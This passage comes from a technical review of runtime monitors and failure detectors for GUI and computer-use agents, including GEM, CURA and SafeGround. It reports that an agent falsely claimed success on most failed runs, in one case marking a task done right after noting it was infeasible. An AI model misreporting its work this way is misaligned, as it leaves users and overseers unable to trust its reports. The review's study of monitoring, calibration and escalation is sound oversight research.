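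It is fairer to compare each planner with the same model working alone. With GPT-5.5 as planner, the rate was 12.6% to 17.5%, depending on the executor. Qwen3.5-122B (2026) improved far more, with its rate falling from 57.8% alone to 4.1% or 2.6% as planner. Separating the check from the action seems promising. A feasibility check also refused 20 of 27 infeasible desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark.

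However, the researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. A planner that rejected everything would have a false-continue rate of 0%, so the figures can't show whether Qwen3.5-122B got better at telling impossible tasks from feasible ones or just rejected more tasks overall. The paper gives the pairs a combined score for feasible and impossible tasks, but it takes the feasible part from the executor working alone, which assumes that the planner never stops a task it should allow. Running the same pairs on the 2,327 original tasks would show how often the planner makes that mistake.

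## What happens when interfaces or agents change?

An app update can change how a screen looks, what its buttons do, or both. Developers can also retrain the agent, which changes its abilities but not the screens. GEM compares new inputs with a fixed set of training inputs, so it may detect a new look but can't detect when a button that looks the same has a new function.

The table covers an update to an app that the agent used to handle well. It assumes a simple detector that warns if and only if the screen looks different.

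| | Agent still succeeds | Agent now fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen looks the same** | Correct silence: the update only fixes a spelling mistake in the help pages | Missed detection: the bin icon used to move a message to a trash folder, and now deletes it for good |
| **Screen looks different** | False alarm: a redesigned banking app has new colours but the same buttons and steps | Justified warning: a spinning wheel that the agent can't operate replaces the box for typing a time |

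When the agent improves, GEM makes a different kind of error by raising false alarms. Suppose the agent used to fail in some app and GEM correctly stopped it there. If developers then train the agent to use that app, GEM will keep stopping it because the screens haven't changed.

### Restyled pages, smaller pages and reworded instructions

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested how often a new look causes failure on saved web pages. They took 390 steps and prepared four versions of each page: the original, one with new styles and shuffled buttons, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. Three 7-billion-parameter models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to click the same element in every version, both with and without writing out their reasoning.

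Restyling the page changed whether the models clicked correctly in 14.9% of comparisons with the original, but the changes nearly cancelled out. 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.2 percentage points. The 70% zoom changed about as many outcomes, but 485 became wrong and only 241 became right, a net loss of 5.2 points. The loss from zooming ranged from 3.3 to 7.9 points depending on the model and type of instruction, and was statistically significant in 9 of 12 tests.

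The researchers conclude that the models remember positions at a fixed scale, and some clicks did land where the target had been at full size. A simpler cause may also be that a button at 70% zoom has only 49% of its full-size area, which makes it harder to hit.

Rewording the instruction lowered accuracy far more. When the instruction identified the target by a neighbour ("the button above 'Email'") instead of by its own label, accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points on the same unchanged pages.

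We can use these results to estimate how well a perfect detector of each change would predict wrong clicks. If half of the inputs had the change, the detector's AUROC, averaged over the three models, would be about 51% for restyling, 53% for zoom and 75% for rewording. So detecting every redesign would be almost useless for predicting errors here. Detecting difficult wording would be fairly useful, but GEM may be poorly suited to it, because a few changed words probably move its embedding much less than a redesigned page does.

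The test covers single clicks on web pages and uses models from 2025. Some of the restyled pages don't look like anything a company would publish. Real redesigns may also change the steps of a task, which the test keeps fixed.

### Old and new versions of the same site

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) does change the steps needed to complete a task. It includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The first five range from early web designs to current ones, and the sixth is mostly a clean, minimal interface. The 231 goals and the underlying content stay the same, but the versions differ in how search works, which features exist and whether pop-up adverts interrupt the user. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version.

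The researchers trained a small text model, Qwen3-4B, on recordings from particular versions. The model received a text outline of each page instead of a screenshot.

| Training recordings | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
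| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

(All values are percentages of tasks completed.)

When trained only on version 1, the model succeeded steadily less often as the design moved further from that version. This is the best evidence so far for treating unfamiliarity as a warning sign. On version 5, the model did much worse than it had without training, so the training seems to have made it less adaptable.

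The model trained on five versions had never seen version 6 either, but its success rate there was only about 1.5 points below its average on the others. A warning on version 6 would therefore be mostly pointless for this model, though it would make sense for the other one. GEM might reflect this difference, since training inputs from five designs should produce a wider spread of distances, but nobody has checked.

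Agents were more sensitive to the interface's design when they used screenshots. Without extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B completed between 20.4% and 27.8% of tasks, depending on the design, when it read the page's HTML code. When it received screenshots with numbered labels on the elements, it completed between 2.6% and 21.4%.

Updates can also make tasks easier. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents the same tasks in four releases of six desktop programs. Both models they tested did better in the newest release of every program than in the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%, partly because newer releases replace long chains of operations with single ones. These agents controlled the programs through code, so the results may not carry over to agents that use a GUI. If they do, a detector fitted to the old release could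 start warning about instructions just as the agent gets better at carrying them out.

### Learning an unseen app

An agent can practise in a new app instead of stopping. In *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a phone agent attempts practice tasks in apps absent from its earlier training, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The system uses these attempts to write notes on procedures, common failures and how to confirm that a task is complete, and adds these notes to the agent's prompt. It also uses the attempts to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

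In one test, an agent trained on 12 apps practised on eight tasks in each of five new apps, then attempted 48 new tasks of the same types. It completed 27.1% of the new tasks without practice, 35.0% with notes alone, 37.5% with the adapter alone and 45.0% with both. The 27.1% and 37.5% figures come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could affect the comparison.

In a harder test, the evaluation tasks were of different types from the practice tasks. Success rose from 38.6% to 40.0% with the adapter alone, 48.1% with notes alone and 52.9% with both. Most of the improvement came in apps with purposes similar to those the agent already knew. In new categories, such as maps and recipes, success rose only from 29.4% to 34.3%, or about two and a half extra successes in 51 attempts.

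The notes are awkward for a detector because they raise the agent's success without changing the model's weights or the app's screens. If GEM uses only the screenshot and the user's instruction, every distance stays the same, and GEM keeps stopping the agent in apps the agent has learned. If GEM's input also includes the notes, they may shift the distances on familiar screens too.

Practising in a new app isn't always practical. Practising in each app took roughly 9 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Guo and colleagues used emulated phones that they could reset after each attempt, but an agent practising on a real phone could send messages or delete photos.

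### A transfer test on GUI-Odyssey

Some components may carry over to new apps without practice. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose among three actions proposed by an existing agent. During training, the model also learned to predict an embedding of the next screen, so that its choices would account for an action's consequences.

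This model was trained on AndroidControl and AITZ, then tested without adaptation on 160 tasks (1,598 steps) from GUI-Odyssey, a phone dataset whose tasks often span several apps. With GUI-Owl-7B proposing the actions, the share of correct steps rose from 33.73% to 34.73%, or about 16 more correct steps. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 52.07% to 52.13%, or one more correct step.

This is weak evidence for the paper's claim of reliable transfer. It mainly shows that the component did no harm, whereas two other methods that generate whole future screens lowered both agents' success.

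The dataset labels also don't reliably indicate difficulty. With the component added, Qwen3-VL-8B got 52.13% of steps right on the "out-of-distribution" GUI-Odyssey and 45.62% on the "in-distribution" AITZ. A detector that separated the two datasets perfectly would have stopped the agent on GUI-Odyssey, where it did better.

Yu and colleagues discard the next-screen prediction after training. A developer could keep it and compare each prediction with the screen that appears. If tapping the bin icon normally leads back to the inbox but now brings up a notice about permanent deletion, the mismatch would reveal the new function. The first message would be lost because the agent would already have tapped the icon, but the check could protect the rest.

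### Refitting the detector

What a developer must redo depends mainly on whether the encoder has changed, because GEM takes its embeddings from there.

| Change | Do the old embeddings move? | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| An app gets a new look | No | Check that the agent still works there, then add the new screens and refit |
| The agent learns an app from notes | Not if GEM ignores the notes | Add the app's screens and refit |
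| Developers retrain only the layers after the encoder | No | Add any newly learned apps, refit, and retest the old ones |
| Developers retrain the encoder | Yes | Recompute all the embeddings, the centroid and the mixture |

Even a small change to the encoder can make the detector unreliable. In the earlier example, GEM accepted distances of 7 to 13 and 16.5 to 19.5, around groups of familiar inputs centred on 10 and 18. Suppose retraining makes every distance 10% longer. The second group now centres on 19.8, just outside its accepted range, and GEM gives false alarms on about 71% of that group's screens. The first group now centres on 11, still inside its range, and is mostly unaffected.

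Retesting matters because an agent can lose old skills while learning new ones. In *Continual GUI Agents*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on phone, desktop and web data in turn. One model, GUI-Actor, located 76.4% of phone icons after the phone stage but only 70.7% after the desktop and web stages, although it got better at locating text on phones. A detector that only added the new platforms to its reference set would miss this decline.

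Confidence thresholds can also go out of date. *GUI-AC* (2026) reports that, over a similar sequence of training stages, agents became less certain about where to click as training moved from phone to desktop to web. A threshold chosen on phones would therefore produce more warnings in later stages, whether or not the agent made more mistakes.

Adding a newly learned app sounds simple, but it moves the centroid. If the old set has $k$ inputs and the new app adds $r$, the new centroid is

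$$\mu' = \frac{k\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{r} e_i^{\text{new}}}{k + r}$$

This needs only the old centroid and the old count. The mixture is harder to update, because it needs the distance of every old input from the new centroid:

$$\lVert e_i - \mu' \rVert^2 = \lVert e_i - \mu \rVert^2 + 2(e_i - \mu)^\top(\mu - \mu') + \lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2$$

The middle term depends on the direction of each old embedding, which GEM discards, so a developer who has kept only the distances can't update them. Storing the embeddings as well solves this. For a dataset the size of AITZ, with 1,000 numbers per embedding, they take up about 75 megabytes.

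Leaving the centroid where it is and giving the new app its own accepted range needs no old data, but it can badly weaken the detector. If the new app's distances centre on 14.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, its range is 13.0 to 16.6. That fills the gap between the two existing ranges, so GEM now accepts everything from 7 to 19.5, including any unrelated app whose distances fall in that range. A full refit can have the same effect, since GEM still can't distinguish two apps at the same distance from the centroid. A nearest-neighbour detector would have less of this problem, because when an app is added, the only new inputs it accepts are those close to that app's screens.

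### When the training data are missing

Refitting is easy for the agent's own developers, who have the training data. But many companies use agents that someone else trained, and often they can download the weights but not the training data. Embeddings stored from the old encoder no longer help once the encoder changes.

The natural substitute for the original data is a new reference set of screens from tasks that the agent completes successfully. This set may be better than the original because it represents what the agent can do rather than what it saw. However, the final result of each task needs a separate check, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed. If the reference set included those failed runs, the detector would gradually learn to accept the agent's mistakes.

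The nine-backbone comparison used AITZ as the reference for every model, as a rough substitute for the model's own training data. For a broadly trained model such as UI-TARS, a GEM warning means that a screen is unlike AITZ, which is only weak evidence that the screen is unlike the data the model was trained on.

A company can at least measure false alarms on its own tasks. If GEM gives no warnings on 300 independent screens that the agent handles correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate on such screens is below 1%. Screens from the same task aren't independent, so the company would need screens from close to 300 different tasks.

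### Is GEM a static detector too?

Wu and colleagues argue that system upgrades and new apps make "static external classifiers" increasingly impractical. The "external" part of this criticism doesn't apply to GEM, which uses the agent's own encoder. GEM is also easier to update than a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, because it needs only the familiar ones.

GEM is still static once fitted, though it is easy to refit. The algorithm doesn't update the centroid or the accepted ranges when an app changes or the agent learns something. The paper acknowledges a gap between its experiments and real, changing environments, and its datasets don't follow an app through its updates.

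No published study appears to have tested any detector across successive versions of the same app. *TimeWarp* would suit a first test. Researchers could train one screenshot-based agent on version 1 and another on versions 1 to 5, fit GEM to each agent's training screens, and compare its warnings with the agent's failures in every version. If GEM tracked competence, it would give more warnings for the first agent as the designs became less like version 1, and few for the second agent on version 6. The researchers should also add a version that looks identical to an old one but changes what a few buttons do. GEM would receive the same input as before, so it would miss every failure that those buttons caused on first use.

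## When should a warning stop the agent, and what should happen next?

GEM stops the agent and alerts the user as soon as one screen falls outside its accepted distances. This may be sensible before a bank transfer but merely annoying when the agent is setting an alarm. A better policy would depend on how often false warnings interrupt ordinary tasks, how likely the agent is to fail after a warning, and whether another response, such as asking the user a question or calling a stronger model, would work better than stopping.

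### False alarms over a whole task

If a detector wrongly flags each familiar screen with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% per familiar screen gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 screens. GEM's three-standard-deviation rule would lower the rate to 0.3% if the distances followed the fitted bell curves. Even at that rate, false alarms would interrupt about one in twelve 30-screen tasks (8.6%).

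False alarms probably cluster because consecutive screens resemble one another, which makes the rate per screen a poor guide to the rate per task. Suppose again that the detector wrongly flags 5% of screens and each task has 20 screens. It could interrupt just 5% of tasks, if it flags every screen in one task out of twenty and none in the others, or it could interrupt every task, if it flags exactly one screen in each.

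Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about success, using an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the probabilities suggests that the agent completes 25% of tasks. But if heads makes both steps succeed, the true figure is 50%, and if heads makes one succeed and the other fail, it is zero. In general, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two steps' success probabilities and $\rho$ the correlation between their outcomes. If we score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the outcome of step $i$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$, and

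$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

The formula also works for false alarms. If each of two screens has a 5% false-alarm rate and the correlation is 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm is 7.4%, compared with 9.75% under independence. For longer tasks, correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine this chance. Lin and colleagues also found that successes at different steps were positively correlated in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. As a result, beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step probabilities underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded.

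If a developer doesn't know how false alarms at different steps depend on each other, they can only add up the rates. With a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ at each of $T$ steps, the rate for the whole task is at most $T\alpha$. To ensure that false alarms interrupt no more than 10% of 30-step tasks, the developer would then need a rate of at most 0.33% per step. When false alarms cluster in the same tasks, this limit is stricter than necessary, and the detector misses failures it could have caught.

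Setting the threshold on whole tasks is better. The developer collects successful runs, records the highest suspicion score in each, and chooses a threshold that only an acceptable share of those runs exceed. With GEM, the score could be the number of standard deviations to the nearest component. If 90 of 100 successful runs never go above 3.8, a threshold of 3.8 should interrupt about 10% of successful tasks, regardless of how the flagged screens cluster. The runs need to be about as long as the tasks users will give the agent, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

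### What a statistical guarantee covers

A threshold chosen from 100 runs may be too low by chance. Two systems from 2026 account for this with a calibration method called Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if the calibration data would be unlikely if the true error rate were above the user's limit. Both use 95% confidence, but they limit different kinds of error.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, published in February, limit wrong clicks. Their system has the model choose where to click ten times for each instruction, groups the points into regions and measures how scattered they are. The part of the score with the most weight is

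$$U = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of region $i$. If one region has 90% and another has 10%, $U$ is 0.18. If three regions have 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 0.66. The score needs only the model's answers, so it also works with closed models.

SafeGround accepts a click when its score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the share of accepted clicks that are wrong is no higher than a chosen limit. For example, if 25 of 100 accepted clicks in the calibration data are wrong, the true share could plausibly be as high as 33%, so the threshold meets a limit of 34% but not one of 30%.

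This calculation strictly holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. SafeGround instead tests many thresholds and uses the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. This seems to matter little in practice, since the measured error rates stayed below the limits across 100 random splits of the data.

A bigger problem is that strict error limits may be unattainable. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult benchmark of professional software, the lowest limit tested for handing over clicks was 34%. One of the six models, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet a limit of 34%, 38% or 42% at any threshold. If an agent had an independent 66% chance of getting each click right, it would complete a ten-click task only 1.6% of the time. Everyday apps are easier, but the guarantee would still apply to individual clicks, not whole tasks.

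SafeGround also doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose a model makes 100 clicks and 55 are right. SafeGround could accept 50 clicks, 17 of them wrong, and meet a 34% limit on errors among accepted clicks. But it would have rejected 22 of the 55 correct clicks, a false alarm rate of 40%.

False alarms are what CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents) limits. It comes from the group that benchmarked detectors of wrong clicks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, published in August, choose a threshold so that, with 95% confidence,

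$$\Pr(\text{an alarm at any step} \mid \text{the run succeeds}) \le \alpha$$

The guarantee covers the whole run, so dependence between steps doesn't weaken it. Calibration needs only successful runs. If none of them raises an alarm, 29 runs are enough to certify a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, 59 are enough for 5%, and 299 for 1%. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, and even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Only experiments can measure how many failures a monitor detects.

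### Detecting failures the agent doesn't report

Kumar and colleagues monitored an agent with three parts, all using Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model. A feasibility check inspects the computer without changing anything, for example by reading files or listing open windows. A planner then writes a plan, and an executor carries it out in up to 100 steps. The agent fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld (80.3%).

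The feasibility check refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones, so the true rate of wrong refusals on tasks like these is probably below 1%. A check that can look beyond the first screen before the agent acts might also handle requests whose problem isn't visible there, such as the alarm that reads out the weather.

After this check, the agent almost never reported failure. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter. The executor had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked the task as done. Claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, barely above the overall success rate of 80.3%, so they provided almost no evidence that a task had succeeded.

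CURA looks for signs of trouble in the agent's behaviour instead. At each step it combines six signals into a score, $S_t$. One is the frequency of phrases such as "going in circles" in the agent's reasoning. The others include the amount of text the agent writes, how unusual the step is compared with steps in successful runs, and whether the agent keeps returning to the same screens. CURA then adds up the evidence:

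$$W_t = \max(0, W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

If the first four scores are 2, 2, −1 and 3, the total after each score is 1.5, 3, 1.5 and 4. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, which is 16.97 for a false alarm limit of 10%.

Because this total includes earlier steps, CURA can detect an agent that is stuck in a loop, which GEM cannot. The disadvantage is that the alarm may come late. If every step scored 2, it would sound on the twelfth step, when a short task might already be over.

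| False alarm limit | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures and raised about 19 false alarms, so roughly 61% of its alarms were right. That share depends on how often the agent fails. If a better agent failed on only 5% of tasks and CURA's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 25% of the alarms would be right, and users would have more reason to ignore them.

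CURA did best on long, unproductive runs. It detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several apps, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in tasks with documents or the media player. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly, repeated little, and confidently claimed success. Catching those would require a separate check of the result.

Much of the signal comes from failing runs being longer. After a run, the total amount of text the agent wrote predicted failure with an AUROC of 80.2%, compared with 82.8% for CURA's combined score, and the difference could be due to chance. CURA had a clearer advantage during the run. At the 10% limit, it detected 41% of failures in a test on separate data, while alarms based only on the amount of text or the number of steps each detected 34%. A developer who wants a simpler method could get most of the benefit from a well-chosen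 step limit.

The guarantee also depends on the agent staying the same. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the planner with Claude Opus 5 and kept the old threshold, the false alarm rate tripled. A company that changes models therefore has to recalibrate the threshold on successful runs from the new agent, much as GEM needs refitting when the encoder changes.

### Stopping or calling for help

Ending the run whenever CURA raised an alarm lowered the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The test used a threshold tuned to flag 10% of successful runs, and it stopped 29 runs that would have succeeded and about 35 that would have failed. It also reduced the amount of text the agent wrote by 28%.

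OSWorld gives no credit for stopping a failing run early, since the task remains unfinished either way. Stopping can therefore only lower the score, and the eight-point drop doesn't account for any damage that stopping prevents.

Calling for help raised the share to 84.5%. In this version, the alarm brings in Claude Opus 5, which looks at the plan, the recent steps and the current screen, then writes a short correction or orders a new plan, at most twice per run. The researchers reran 70 of the 71 failures this way, leaving out one they had used as a case study, and 23 succeeded. They also reran the 46 successful runs that the alarm had flagged, and eight failed. That makes 290 + 23 − 8 = 305 solved tasks.

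The true gain is probably smaller. An agent can fail a task once and succeed the next time without help, and Kumar and colleagues note that such variation could account for 13 of the 23 recoveries. All but one of the failed tasks were attempted again, but most of the successful ones weren't, so few successes could turn into failures. The researchers also didn't test calling for help at random moments. The experiment shows that the whole system may work better than the original agent, but not how much of the improvement comes from the alarm's timing.

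A simple formula shows when any response to a warning will increase the number of completed tasks. Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which the agent fails without intervention. Let $r$ be the share of those failures that the response turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

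$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d$$

This is positive when

$$p > \frac{d}{r + d}$$

For CURA's calls for help, $r$ is 23 out of 70, or 33%, and $d$ is 8 out of 290, or 2.8%. If these rates hold, calling for help should benefit any agent that fails on more than about 8% of tasks. This agent failed on 19.7%. For stopping, $r$ is zero, so the condition can never hold.

Vasudev and colleagues found that $d$ can be high. They trained a small model that predicted the failures of text-based agents with an AUROC of 94%. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's instructions. On questions from the HotPotQA benchmark, the best version of this system left one agent's success rate unchanged and lowered another's by 2.3 percentage points. The success rate of a third agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. The prediction model was fairly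 accurate for all three agents, so most of the difference seems to come from how they reacted to interruption.

The response did help on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a trial of 50 tasks, Qwen3-8B failed on 89%, with $r$ at about 12% and $d$ at about 56%. These values of $r$ and $d$ give a threshold of 82%. The failure rate was slightly above that, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

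The researchers recommend a trial of this size before deploying such a system. The trial takes little effort, but at an 11% success rate, 50 tasks yield only five or six successes, which is too few to estimate $d$ well. A developer whose agent rarely succeeds or rarely fails would need a larger trial.

### Sending flagged steps to a stronger model

Wu and colleagues tried something similar with GEM. They tested their phone agent on steps from AITZ and OS-Kairos, and whenever GEM flagged a step, GPT-4o chose the action instead. The share of correct steps rose from 49.38% to 58.78%. Accuracy on clicks rose from 45.14% to 55.40%, while accuracy on scrolling stayed at 63.11%.

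The gain of 9.4 points shows that GPT-4o did better than the phone agent on the steps that GEM flagged, but not that GEM was a good way to choose them. The comparison includes only the original model, the fine-tuned agent, and the fine-tuned agent with GEM. Wu and colleagues don't report what the results would have been if GPT-4o had handled every step or a random selection of steps, or what share of steps they sent to it.

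These omissions make the gain hard to interpret. Suppose GEM flagged 15% of the steps. If GPT-4o alone would have got 70% of the whole mixture right, using it for every step would have beaten the combined system, and sending it a random 15% of steps would have gained about 3 points. GEM's main contribution would then be saving money. But if GPT-4o alone would have got only 40% right, sending it a random 15% would have lowered accuracy, and the gain would be good evidence that GEM chose the right steps.

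The 15% figure assumes the same share of OS-Kairos inputs as in GEM's main experiment, and it may be too low. Even if the phone agent got all of those steps wrong, GPT-4o would have had to get at least 63% of them right to gain 9.4 points from 15% of the steps. That is a high rate for a model that struggles to locate elements on a screen, so the mixture probably contained more OS-Kairos steps.

SafeGround provides a clearer test because the accuracy of both models is known. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B clicked correctly 52.41% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 53.28%, so choosing between them at random would average somewhere between the two. When Wang and colleagues used Holo1.5-7B for the clicks that SafeGround accepted and Gemini for the rest, accuracy was 58.66%. The uncertainty score therefore identified clicks on which Gemini was more likely to be right, even though the two models were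 about equally accurate overall.

If a detector such as ConflictGuard finds that the instruction contradicts the screen, the agent should usually check with the user. A stronger model can help with an unfamiliar screen or a target that is hard to click, but it can't click a button that doesn't exist or determine which of two contacts the user meant.

### Asking the user

In *VeriOS*, a project with the same lead author as GEM, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to ask questions. They collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, about 60% of which show a situation where the agent shouldn't simply go ahead. In these situations, the user may have left out necessary information, several options may fit the request, the screen may show a fault such as a lost connection, or the next action may be sensitive, such as sharing the user's location.

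The agent first identifies the type of situation. If it is normal, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks a question, receives an answer and then must choose an action without asking again. The researchers trained it on both parts of this process, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

| Situation | Test screens | Best of 13 existing models | VeriOS 32B, fine-tuning only | VeriOS 32B, with reinforcement learning |
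|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid options | 42 | 23.81 | 45.24 | 47.62 |
| Missing information | 14 | 21.43 | 71.43 | 73.21 |
| Fault on the screen | 22 | 59.09 | 81.82 | 84.09 |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 81.48 | 92.59 | 94.12 |
| Normal | 82 | 71.95 | 69.51 | 70.12 |
| All | 187 | 54.01 | 68.98 | 73.83 |

(Scores are percentages of steps with the correct action, and the best existing model differs between rows. The numbers of screens are calculated from the published percentages.)

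The headline score of 73.83% doesn't match the scores for the separate situations, which average 70.4% when weighted by the number of screens. The figures for the version without reinforcement learning are consistent, and by those figures the advantage over the best existing model is 15 points rather than 20.

Part of that advantage comes from the answers. The existing models score the same on normal screens as in a test without questions or answers, so they apparently had neither here. No model can type an address that the user never provided. The results show that the whole process of asking and using the answer works, but they don't separately measure how well a model knows when to ask.

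Evidence on that skill is more mixed. The fine-tuned 32B agent identified the type of situation correctly on 74.87% of screens and the 7B version on 80.21%, compared with 46.52% to 60.96% for existing models. Some of the remaining errors may be harmless, such as confusing missing information with a choice between options, since the agent should ask in both cases. Unnecessary questions on normal screens matter more, but the paper doesn't report how common they are. Most screens in everyday use are normal, so even a low rate of unnecessary questions would add up over a task, as false alarms do.

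The test also used single steps and answers written in advance. A real user might misunderstand the question, reply an hour later or get tired of answering. A question still has a clear advantage over a bare warning, because the user learns what the agent needs and doesn't have to take over the device. From a GEM warning, the user learns only that something about the input is unusual.

*Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (Hao, Wang and Zhou, 2025) describes RecAgent, which has a component that checks after each successful action whether it needs the user's input. In the paper's example, the agent is ordering coffee and asks how sweet it should be. RecAgent completed 47.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 40.5% for the agent it is based on, but those tests didn't involve the component that asks questions, so they don't show whether asking helps.

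The improvement came from two other components. One narrows the screen down to the elements most relevant to the current step. The other checks whether an action worked and, if it didn't, goes back and tries a different element. Backtracking this way raised the success rate only from 40.5% to 42.1% alone, but from 43.5% to 47.8% when combined with the narrower selection. It takes little extra work and doesn't interrupt the user, provided that the agent can undo the action.

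### When stopping is worth the interruption

Whether to stop depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent will fail if it continues, $E$ the average cost of a failure, and $C$ the cost of interrupting the task, including any work the user then has to do. Continuing costs $qE$ on average and stopping costs $C$, so stopping is better when

$$q > \frac{C}{E}$$

This is a version of a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer.

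CURA's results give rough values for $q$. At the 10% limit, about 61% of runs with an alarm failed, compared with about 13% of runs without one. Suppose an interruption takes 10 minutes of the user's time.

| Average cost of a failure | After an alarm | Without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 minutes | Continue | Continue |
| 16 to 76 minutes | Stop | Continue |
| Over 76 minutes | Stop | Stop |

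The alarm affects the decision only in the middle row. When failures are minor, the user is better off letting the agent try. When they are very serious, even a 13% chance of failure is too high, and the agent shouldn't do the task unattended whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. With a more accurate monitor, the middle row would cover a wider range of severity, because the risk of failure would be higher after an alarm and lower without one.

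Calling for help can be better than either stopping or continuing. Suppose it takes one minute and rescues a third of the runs that would fail, about the rate in CURA's experiment, without causing any others to fail. Calling for help after an alarm would then reduce the risk of failure from 61% to about 41%. Continuing is best if a failure wastes less than about 5 minutes, and stopping is best if it wastes more than about 22. Calling for help is best in between, even in some cases where stopping would be better than continuing.

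Lin and colleagues argue for comparing responses in this way rather than relying on the risk of failure alone. A run that has just opened the wrong file and one that is about to email the wrong person can be equally likely to fail, but the file is easy to close, while the email can't be taken back once it is sent. Lin and colleagues call the expected benefit of responding, compared with continuing, the intervention advantage. Responding is worthwhile when this advantage exceeds the cost of responding.

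A warning needs to come before the agent does something it can't undo, such as sending an email. CURA's median warning came 31 steps before the end of the run, but we don't know how many warnings came before the first irreversible action. Stopping can also do more harm later in a task. Stopping before a bank transfer leaves everything as it was, but stopping halfway through a password change may lock the user out.

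For actions such as payments, deletions and messages, a fixed rule is probably better than a detector. The agent can ask for confirmation just before the final tap, whether or not anything looks unusual. This takes the user a few seconds rather than 10 minutes, and also protects against failures that no monitor detects. It works only if the user reads the confirmation, which becomes less likely the more often one appears, so the rule should cover only actions that are hard to reverse.

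The same calculation isn't yet possible for GEM because Wu and colleagues don't report the agent's failure rate on the screens GEM flags or on the screens it accepts.
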